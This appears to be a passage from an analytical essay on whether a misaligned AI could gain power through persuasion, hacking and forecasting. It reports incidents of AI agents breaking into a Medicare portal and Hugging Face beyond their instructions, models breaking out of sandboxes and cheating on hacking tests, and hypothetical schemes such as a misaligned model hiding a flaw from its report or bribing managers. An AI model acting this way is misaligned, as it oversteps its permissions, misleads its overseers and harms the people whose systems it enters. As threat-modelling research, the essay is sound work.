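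In the second experiment, newer models tried to change people's existing views in either direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinions by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8.

Chen and colleagues told the models just to persuade in some conversations, and to persuade with information in others. The second instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations that relied heavily on sources and numbers moved opinions no further than others did. Opinions shifted more when the AI urged the listener to do something, such as call a representative, and less when it openly argued against the listener's position. These are only correlations, and an AI may well argue more with people who are already resisting it. All the models wrote at full speed, so the results don't conflict with the finding that slowing an AI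 down removes its lead. They suggest that its speed may help for reasons other than letting it present more facts.

Skill matters as well as speed. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 people read texts on ten political issues. Texts by GPT-4, now an old model, moved opinions no more than neutral texts did. But a small open model became more persuasive after extra training on persuasive arguments. Because participants only read finished texts, quick replies can't explain the gain.

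Writing a lot also achieves little if the AI isn't trying to change anyone's mind. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first asked ChatGPT for advice, some asked another person, and some decided alone. The AI wrote about 525 words per conversation, eight times as many as the human advisers, and people found it much more convincing. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

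When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how it would divide the money, it chose to give everything to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested giving about £37, almost the same amount as the human advisers. It seems to have adapted to what each person already wanted. An AI with its own use for the money would presumably push harder.

### From opinions to actions

An AI seeking power needs people to act, and changing their opinions may not be enough. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In the larger of the two experiments, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by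 19.7 percentage points.

The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that won the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at winning signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. An AI that could mix all the strategies increased signatures by 23.7 points. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An AI recruiting helpers might therefore do best by looking for people who already partly agree with it, much as Cortés looked for peoples with a grievance against the Aztecs. Having many copies of itself would help it find them.

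In the fourth experiment in the contest with human experts, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £820,000 for the same charity in earlier years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

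Hackenburg and colleagues didn't include a constrained AI in this experiment, so we can't tell whether speed explains the AI's lead. The petition results give some reason to doubt it, since information did less there to make people act. But the AI in the donation experiment used information specifically about what each donation would achieve. Participants also rated it above the canvassers on emotional appeal and on getting them to plan and commit to a gift.

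In September 2026 the researchers went back to the participants. Five to ten months after the political conversations, 2,782 people rated the statements again. The AI's effect on their ratings had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

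How much this fading matters depends on the plan. A political movement needs supporters who stay convinced, so an AI building one would have to keep talking to them. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. But a manager only has to stay convinced long enough to approve a payment to a fake supplier.

The experiments differ from most real persuasion in other ways. The participants were paid to talk with strangers by text. Experienced negotiators, salespeople and politicians didn't take part, and they might do better, especially face to face. A person may also trust a friend's short message more than a stranger's long one. Outside a paid survey, few people would give a stranger 14 minutes of attention. An AI that already works in an office would get attention more easily. The bookkeeping AI's colleagues ask it questions every day and read the answers.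 If large payments need a second signature, though, convincing one colleague isn't enough.

### Acting against one's own interest

In a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest, particularly if the trained people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that human speed is a handicap in only a few real-world tasks, such as chess. In many other tasks, they think, trained people already do nearly as well as possible because the remaining errors come from chance.

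The contest with expert persuaders contradicts part of this reasoning, because speed mattered a good deal in text conversations and world-class debaters fell well short of the best possible performance. But it does not refute the prediction itself. Changing one's opinion of a government policy requires no sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate of their own accord, and a donation from a £1 bonus is no better a test. The debaters also had neither a team nor the simple tools that the prediction allows.

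"Against their own self-interest" can also mean either that someone knowingly does something that harms them, or that a persuader has convinced them it will help, as happens to victims of fraud. Very few people can get a stranger to knowingly harm themselves, and perhaps AI can't do much better. But deception would be enough for most of what a misaligned AI might want from people.

In several experiments, people lost something by going along with the persuader. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. During the quiz, a persuader chatted with them and argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 46% of the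 time when the AI argued for it and 35% of the time when a human did.

Here the AI was better than the human persuaders at getting people to act against their financial interest. But the amounts were small, the quiz takers didn't know they were losing money, and the humans persuading them were survey participants with no special training. The AI also became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the humans did not.

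Liu and colleagues suggest that the AI won by expressing more conviction. The later contest with debaters doesn't support this as a general explanation, because the AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans in that contest.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, used a game in which the persuader has to mislead a target by choosing which facts to reveal. The target picks one of three policy proposals and knows only some of their effects. If the target knew everything, it would reject the persuader's favourite, so the persuader has to mention some facts and withhold others. When people played the target, they earned a dollar for choosing the option best for them. OpenAI's o3 model still led them to its own favourite more often than human persuaders did, most clearly when it could see what they knew and wanted.

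The researchers also replaced the human target with a simple program that responded only to relevant facts and ignored rhetoric. When o3 first had to find out what the program knew and valued, it did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well. Since o3 wasn't better than people at working out what a listener was thinking, it seems to have persuaded the human targets through general rhetorical skill. Its success therefore looks more like skilled use of a familiar method than a new method of influence.

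Google DeepMind tested manipulation more directly in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). Two groups discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them one way. For one of these groups, the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. A third group read cards with one-sided arguments instead.

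Afterwards, participants could put some of their own bonus money behind their choice:

| What participants could spend money on | AI told to manipulate | AI given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing in the strategy they had chosen | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Donating to a group that shared their view of the policy | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Buying a trial of the supplement | 11% | 10% | 10% |

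Only the differences for investment were statistically significant. Participants believed the money might either double or halve, so investing wasn't clearly against their interest. The experiments had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether the AI did better than a person would have.

In the policy conversations, the AI used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its messages when instructed to, and in 8.8% when given only a goal. Yet the two versions usually had about the same effect on what people believed and did. People who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to adopt the AI's position. If this holds more widely, an AI trying to influence people would gain little from these tactics and could rely mostly on plain one-sided advocacy.

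No ethical experiment can completely settle the prediction. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't justify causing participants real harm, so the stakes have to stay low. Fraud is better evidence of how far persuasion can go, because criminals are willing to harm their victims.

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks, then steers them into a fake investment. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations. Many of the workers are trafficked and follow scripts under threat of violence. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did nothing but find targets and win their trust by text. Managers then took over to get the money.

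People with a script and a few weeks' patience can evidently persuade others to do ruinous things. An AI that was only as good as these workers could run the same scam without a guarded compound that police could raid. An AI might also be better at the scam than they are. Gressel and colleagues had 22 participants chat for a week with two partners. Participants were told that both were people, but one was an AI. They trusted the AI more. When their partners asked them to do something, 46% complied with the AI and 18% with the human, or roughly ten people against four. The sample was very small and nobody lost their savings, but the relationships lasted much longer than those in the other experiments.

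The AI in the quiz lost influence as people learned that its advice was unreliable. The scammers avoid this by letting their victims withdraw some early "winnings", so that the investment seems to work. An AI could similarly be honest and useful for months before asking for the one favour it wanted.

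## Known hacking techniques at machine speed

Hacking is a second test of whether a familiar method becomes more dangerous when an AI uses it faster and in more places. In the persuasion contest, the AI lost its lead over trained debaters when researchers slowed it down, and even at full speed it had to wait for people to read its messages. Computers respond at once, so speed may matter more in hacking than in persuasion.

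A large program can have millions of lines of code, and an attacker may need to find only one mistake in them. That takes a lot of reading and testing, and most people run out of patience or money long before they have checked all of the code. Once somebody finds a flaw in a popular program, they may be able to use it to break into every machine that runs the program.

Attackers also try to use a flaw before defenders repair it. The program's developers can publish a repair, called a patch, but the owners of the machines have to install it. Suppose a million servers share a flaw, and every week their owners patch half of those that remain. Attackers who need 30 days to build a working attack will find about 51,000 servers still open. If AI cuts the 30 days to one, the same attack will reach about 906,000 servers, almost 18 times as many. To get back to 51,000, the owners would have to patch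 half of the remaining servers every 5.6 hours.

### An espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a handful of the targets.

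This was misuse by people, not misalignment. The operators chose the targets. They deceived Claude by saying that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and by splitting the attack into small jobs that each looked legitimate.

Still, Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign's tactical work, at times making several requests a second. People mostly approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack or choosing which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while its operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. If longer jobs took longer to review, one person could have supervised 24 to 30 such jobs at once.

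The group used familiar methods, relying overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers already use. Its own programming mainly connected those tools to Claude. Anthropic concludes that attackers increasingly gain ability by organising tools anyone can get rather than by inventing new ones.

Claude also made mistakes that a careful human spy would avoid. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported stolen login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything. An AI of the same ability working alone might have wasted days on its own false leads, and Anthropic regarded these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The sustained activity also eventually exposed the campaign.

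A year later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools did nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do. But the AI agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned immediately from failure and cost little to run.

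They were also noisy and so easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that later tools may be stealthier. It believes that ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen. Many organisations had managed without it because nobody happened to look for their mistakes. The agency says a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. An AI can therefore rely on known methods if its victims have left known weaknesses open.

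### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). The flaws became known as PHP2Shell.

The flaws were newly discovered, but looking for mistakes in code is an old method. Experts could understand the flaws as soon as they read about them, so the discoveries were new only in the weak sense.

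*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attempts began on October 17, four days before the patches, and that many servers ran outdated versions of PHP. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts. German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked so far, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

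One reason was that the flaws were hard to exploit. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) cites experts who said that most of the published example attacks worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. Defenders also moved quickly. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, 2026).

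Five days without a disaster don't show that the danger had passed, because servers that nobody updates stay vulnerable while attackers improve their tools. But the episode does show that more attempts help only if each one has some chance of success. Flooding a bank with false invoices works for that reason. If an attack doesn't work outside the laboratory, millions of attempts may achieve nothing until someone with enough skill makes it work.

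### Attacks without a human operator

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measures that skill. In one set of tests, it estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the longest tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this task length doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026, a doubling time shorter than the eight months AISI had estimated the previous November.

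Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did better than the trend. They succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, so AISI could no longer measure their limit precisely.

AISI also builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, in which an AI has to carry out a whole attack by itself.

| Range | What the AI faced | Results |
|---|---|---|
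| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended network; 32 steps, starting from inside | Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Another small, undefended network, starting from inside | Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Stronger security and no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

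AISI published the Zero Energy results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC called them a major step change. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

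The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The NCSC found that AI attackers are noisy, which suggests that a watchful team could have made a considerable difference.

The models found routes that AISI's staff had not put there. Human security testers do the same on ordinary networks, so this takes skill but not necessarily a new method. Speed alone can't explain the results, because GPT-5.6 Sol also worked at machine speed and failed every time. The models differed in how well they used the time they had.

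More computing can partly make up for less skill. On AISI's earlier ranges, models got further when they could read and write more tokens, and AISI expected more gains beyond the 100 million it allowed. An attacker can also afford a low success rate when each attempt is cheap. At $50 an attempt, attacking a thousand networks would cost $50,000. If 1% of the attacks succeeded, the attacker would have broken into ten networks for $5,000 each.

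### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In the espionage campaign and the AISI ranges, people wanted the AI to attack. Some other incidents come closer to misalignment, because agents got into systems nobody had asked them to enter. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these critical but took months to discover them, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

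A breach of an Australian government website that June shows how little may be needed. An agent was researching public spending on medicines during an internal OpenAI exercise, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). On June 18 it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It opened public and non-public files there, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). It reached four government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The agent got in through a public reporting page, without an account or a password.

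Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the incident had minor direct effects but was "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Similar incidents happened during security tests that summer. Australia's signals intelligence agency (ASD, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, accessed Hugging Face, where AI researchers share their work. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters.

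*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing login details left exposed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which could not solve Zero Energy, was among the models that got into Hugging Face, although the prototype may have done the difficult part.

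People already knew every method described in these accounts. The agents needed an internet connection, some competence and a weakness that the owner hadn't fixed. The bookkeeping AI could do something similar if it came across an administrator's password in a shared folder.

The incidents are much weaker evidence that agents would try to take power. The agent in the Medicare case was working on a research task that people had assigned, and it overstepped the limits on how to do the work. But OpenAI didn't discover the access until mid-August, so an agent that wanted lasting access to the system would have had about eight weeks to set it up.

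### Do more capable models behave worse?

A more capable agent can break into more places but may not be more inclined to try. Anthropic tested this inclination by putting models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs) and counting how often they used files or login details from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

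Mythos 5.2 therefore broke the rule less than a twelfth as often as its predecessor, despite being better at finding flaws. This counts against the idea that greater ability by itself makes a model behave worse. But Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave differently when it doesn't suspect one.

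More use can offset even a real drop in the violation rate. If developers gave Mythos 5.2 thirteen times as much of the same work, they would see about as many violations as before. Each violation could also do more harm, because a model that finds flaws more easily can get further once it is outside.

AISI tested five models from two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, on hacking exercises with clear rules. All five tried to cheat by taking shortcuts or doing things the rules explicitly prohibited, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Training seems to affect how often a model breaks the rules, while ability affects what it can access when it does.

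### Defenders gain speed too

An AI that can find a flaw in a program for an attacker can also find it for the program's developers. The developers have an advantage because they can search the code before they release it. They have already used AI to speed up their repairs. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

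Defenders still seemed to be keeping up in September 2026, when software makers were issuing patches at record rates and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC reported its marked rise two months later. The delay could mean that attackers were slower to adopt AI, in which case the early calm is weak evidence of whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to gain more from AI than defenders in the short term. He cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical. Defenders also have to keep their organisations running. An attacking agent that makes a mistake can usually try again, but a defending agent that wrongly disconnects a hospital's records may harm patients, so managers are reluctant to let it act alone. Chismon thinks autonomous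 defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

Counts of patches also don't show how quickly owners install them. The NCSC now wants organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). An organisation that updates its machines automatically might be able to patch that fast, but one that has to test every patch against twenty-year-old software probably can't, even if AI writes the patch quickly.

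The response to the Medicare breach shows how much of the delay can come from people. On September 10, OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, through a public inbox that staff checked once a day. According to Bot Mutiny, staff read the notice on September 11 and told ASD on September 15, but didn't ask OpenAI for details until September 22. That was more than three months after the break-in. The breach was no longer under way by then, so staff may have felt little urgency. Still, AI that finds flaws faster wouldn't have shortened any of those steps.

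Slow procedures can work in the defenders' favour too, since an attacker that needs a person's permission has to wait like everyone else.

Defenders may also benefit from early access to the best models. AISI found that models anyone can download trailed the strongest ones at hacking by six to ten months in 2025, and that the gap had narrowed by early 2026. If developers let defenders use a new model first, defenders can spend that time fixing flaws before criminals have anything as good.

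This helps much less if the attacker is a misaligned AI. The attacker could be the new model itself, which would have no gap to close. The defenders might also be using copies of that model to check their code. A misaligned copy could fix a thousand flaws and leave one out of its report to keep a way in. To notice the omission, the defenders would need a person or a different model about as good at finding flaws.

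## Better judgement and new methods

Speed alone didn't decide the hacking tests. Quality of intelligence also matters, and it could help a misaligned AI choose better among options people already know or find options nobody has thought of.

### Forecasting against professionals

To choose well among known options, an AI has to predict where each one leads. For example, before the bookkeeping AI offers a manager a bribe, it needs to judge whether he will accept or report it. Political and economic forecasting contests roughly test this kind of judgement, because the questions are mostly about what people will do and the answers eventually become known.

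In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that trained people will keep up with AI at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, as well as at persuasion. They reason that these events have a high "irreducible error", the part of a forecaster's error that comes from chance, and that people already make few errors beyond it. Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time, and a close election may be partly like that. They add that it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

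The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests that come close to testing this. A team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best bots, which are programs that use language models to research questions and estimate probabilities. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the questions both teams answer. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. In the spring 2025 contest, the bots had two hours for each question and the professionals had two days. The professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots.

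For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened ÷ probability the professionals gave to it)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave an event a 60% chance, the bots gave it 49%, and it happened, the bots would score about −20.

| Contest | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
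|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | – |

The bots seemed to be falling further behind until the middle of 2025. Metaculus suggests two reasons. The first two contests had only yes-or-no questions, and the bots did worse on the multiple-choice and numerical questions that came later. The professionals had also improved with practice, and those Metaculus asked said learning to work as a team had helped them more than AI tools.

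By spring 2026 the gap had almost closed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led the summer contest by 0.26 points per question. That is like one team giving a 60% chance to an event that then happens, and the other giving it 59.8%. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time.

The professionals still did better as individuals. Every one of them beat every bot in the second quarter of 2025, nine of the ten did in spring 2026, and four did in the summer.

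Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions that anyone can enter. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. A bot won, the first AI to do so, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), and another came second.

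The Cup has so few questions that luck matters a great deal. Partway through the summer, only two of the ten highest-placed people from the spring were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots was 40th. The winning bots are also specialised programs that guide a model through a long research process. Metaculus's own bot, which gives an ordinary commercial model a simple prompt, came 33rd in the spring Cup, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

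### The help of market prices

Researchers have also compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would compare with newer systems on different questions.

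Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone in 2024, although they normally work in teams and update their forecasts. It also suspects that the AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the market's price for each question, and that price is itself a forecast. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar implies a 36% chance. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

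Dominus (2026) examined this suspicion in *The Copier Line* by comparing 527 sets of forecasts with the market prices. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons. The analysis uses the benchmark's own index, on which always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
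|---|---|
| Ordinary AI models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| Ordinary AI models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who simply repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The ordinary models would have done better by repeating the price than by adjusting it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters seemed to improve on it, and only their leads over the price came close to being convincing. The superforecasters saw prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning, so the benchmark treated them and the models alike in this respect. A forecast close to the price doesn't prove that a model copied it, since a good independent forecast would often be similar.

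Relying on market prices would be a weakness for a misaligned AI, because there is no market price for the chance that a particular manager will report a bribe. The ordinary models had fewer research tools than the strongest entries, so their score without prices probably understates what a specialised system could do. But the score still suggests that some of AI's apparent skill comes from other people's judgement, which an AI with a secret plan could not ask for.

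The Metaculus contests are less open to this criticism because the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Some questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, may still have had published estimates that a bot could look up.

### A ceiling or a crossing point

The ties of 2026 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but they would also occur if that view were wrong. If professionals are close to the limit set by chance, improving bots will catch up with them and then level off. If the limit is much further away, the bots will tie with professionals for a while before overtaking them. Astral Codex Ten therefore proposes watching what happens next, and expects a fairly good idea within a year and a decisive answer within two.

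The bots' change from −1.25 to −0.26 is far too small to show that they are still gaining, which fits a ceiling. But the two teams often disagreed about individual questions. The width of the spring confidence interval implies that the score varied from question to question with a standard deviation of about 18 points, roughly the difference when one team says 50% and the other 60%. If both teams had made perfect use of the same evidence, they would have given the same probabilities, so at least one of them had room to improve.

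The bots and the professionals also had different strengths. Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on the other types, though the samples were small. Someone who knew when to trust each team might have beaten both. But some of the disagreement may come from the teams having found different information, and better judgement wouldn't remove that part.

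de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives another reason to doubt that bots have reached their limit. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, notes that they still fail to read some web pages that people can read, and that fixing this should make them more accurate. He thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's and that its great advantage is speed. In half an hour, it can do research that would take him a week. Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

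If he is right, the bots tied with the professionals by doing more research, much as the AI in the persuasion contest beat trained debaters by writing more. The forecasting record would then be little evidence about quality of intelligence, meaning what an AI could do better than a person with unlimited time. Using more bots doesn't automatically help either. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best.

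Even if there is a real ceiling on forecasting accuracy, an AI could still get expert forecasts cheaply. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one that cost $8 and took five minutes, whereas a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. An AI planning a fraud could get a forecast about each of a thousand possible accomplices for about $8,000.

### From predicting to planning

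A planner has to forecast what would happen if it acted in a certain way, which is a different kind of forecast from the ones in these contests. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AIs did significantly worse on such conditional questions in a test about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought that in November 2026 AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions, but improving.

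Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose the bookkeeping AI notices that managers who receive gifts from suppliers approve invoices faster. The gifts may speed up approval, or suppliers may give gifts mainly to managers who already like them. The AI needs to know what a gift would change. To measure how well AIs answer such causal questions, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on, which an AI plotting in the real world can't do.

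On the other hand, a planner, unlike a contestant, can influence the events it predicts. Chance limits how well anyone can predict an election, but someone who sees the result going the wrong way can spend more money or back another candidate. Private information also helps. An AI that reads a company's mail may know, without exceptional judgement, which supplier the auditors will examine next.

A takeover would also have no close precedent, and forecasters seem to do worse on such events. Alexander points out that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. In November AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. An AI that forecast this badly could misjudge its own chances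 of taking over, but the people who should be preparing for it would be just as likely to underestimate what it could do.

### Moves nobody foresees

Finding an option nobody has thought of could help an AI more than choosing well among known ones. The argument for expecting this runs as follows:

1. There are far more possible plans for gaining power than people have considered.
2. Some of the plans people haven't considered would work better than the known ones, partly because nobody has prepared for them.
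3. A more intelligent AI searches the possible plans better than people do.
4. Such an AI would therefore probably beat people by some means they could not have named in advance.

The usual illustration is that someone playing chess against a champion program can be almost certain of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. On this view, asking exactly how a superintelligence would win is a poor test of whether it would, because knowing the answer would require being as clever as it is.

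But chess programs win with moves that were open to their opponent too, so chess is better evidence that an AI can choose well among known options than that it can find new ones. The two players also start with equal pieces. A strong grandmaster normally has no chance against the best program, but could expect to win a slow game if the program started without its queen. A misaligned AI that starts with a single mailbox, against people who own the computers, may be at a much larger disadvantage.

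In another analogy, a lion tries to work out how a human might defeat it. It would think of teeth and muscles, never of a rifle, and would see no threat in the plans for one if it were shown them. The rifle is a new method in the strong sense to the lion.

The comparison with people and AI is loose, though. The rifle took many people generations of work on metals and gunpowder, and an unarmed person who meets a lion in the open is still in great danger. Lions also never had the chance to prepare, whereas people design AIs, test them, decide which machines they run on, and know a good deal about the laws of physics that any invention must obey. Because the gap between a lion and a human is so large, the analogy doesn't help much with an AI that is only somewhat cleverer than its opponents.

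The second premise is the most doubtful. People have kept finding new ways to get power, from the joint-stock company to the aircraft carrier, so they probably haven't found them all. A superintelligence would gain nothing by searching for longer if the contest for power were like noughts and crosses, where people know how to play without losing, even to a much smarter opponent. But human society is much more complicated. It is unclear how much better the undiscovered methods are, and how hard they are to find.

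Defenders can sometimes stop a plan they didn't foresee. A rule that two people must approve every large payment protects against many frauds that nobody has invented yet. But an unforeseen plan might avoid the rule, for example by changing what the bank's computer counts as a large payment.

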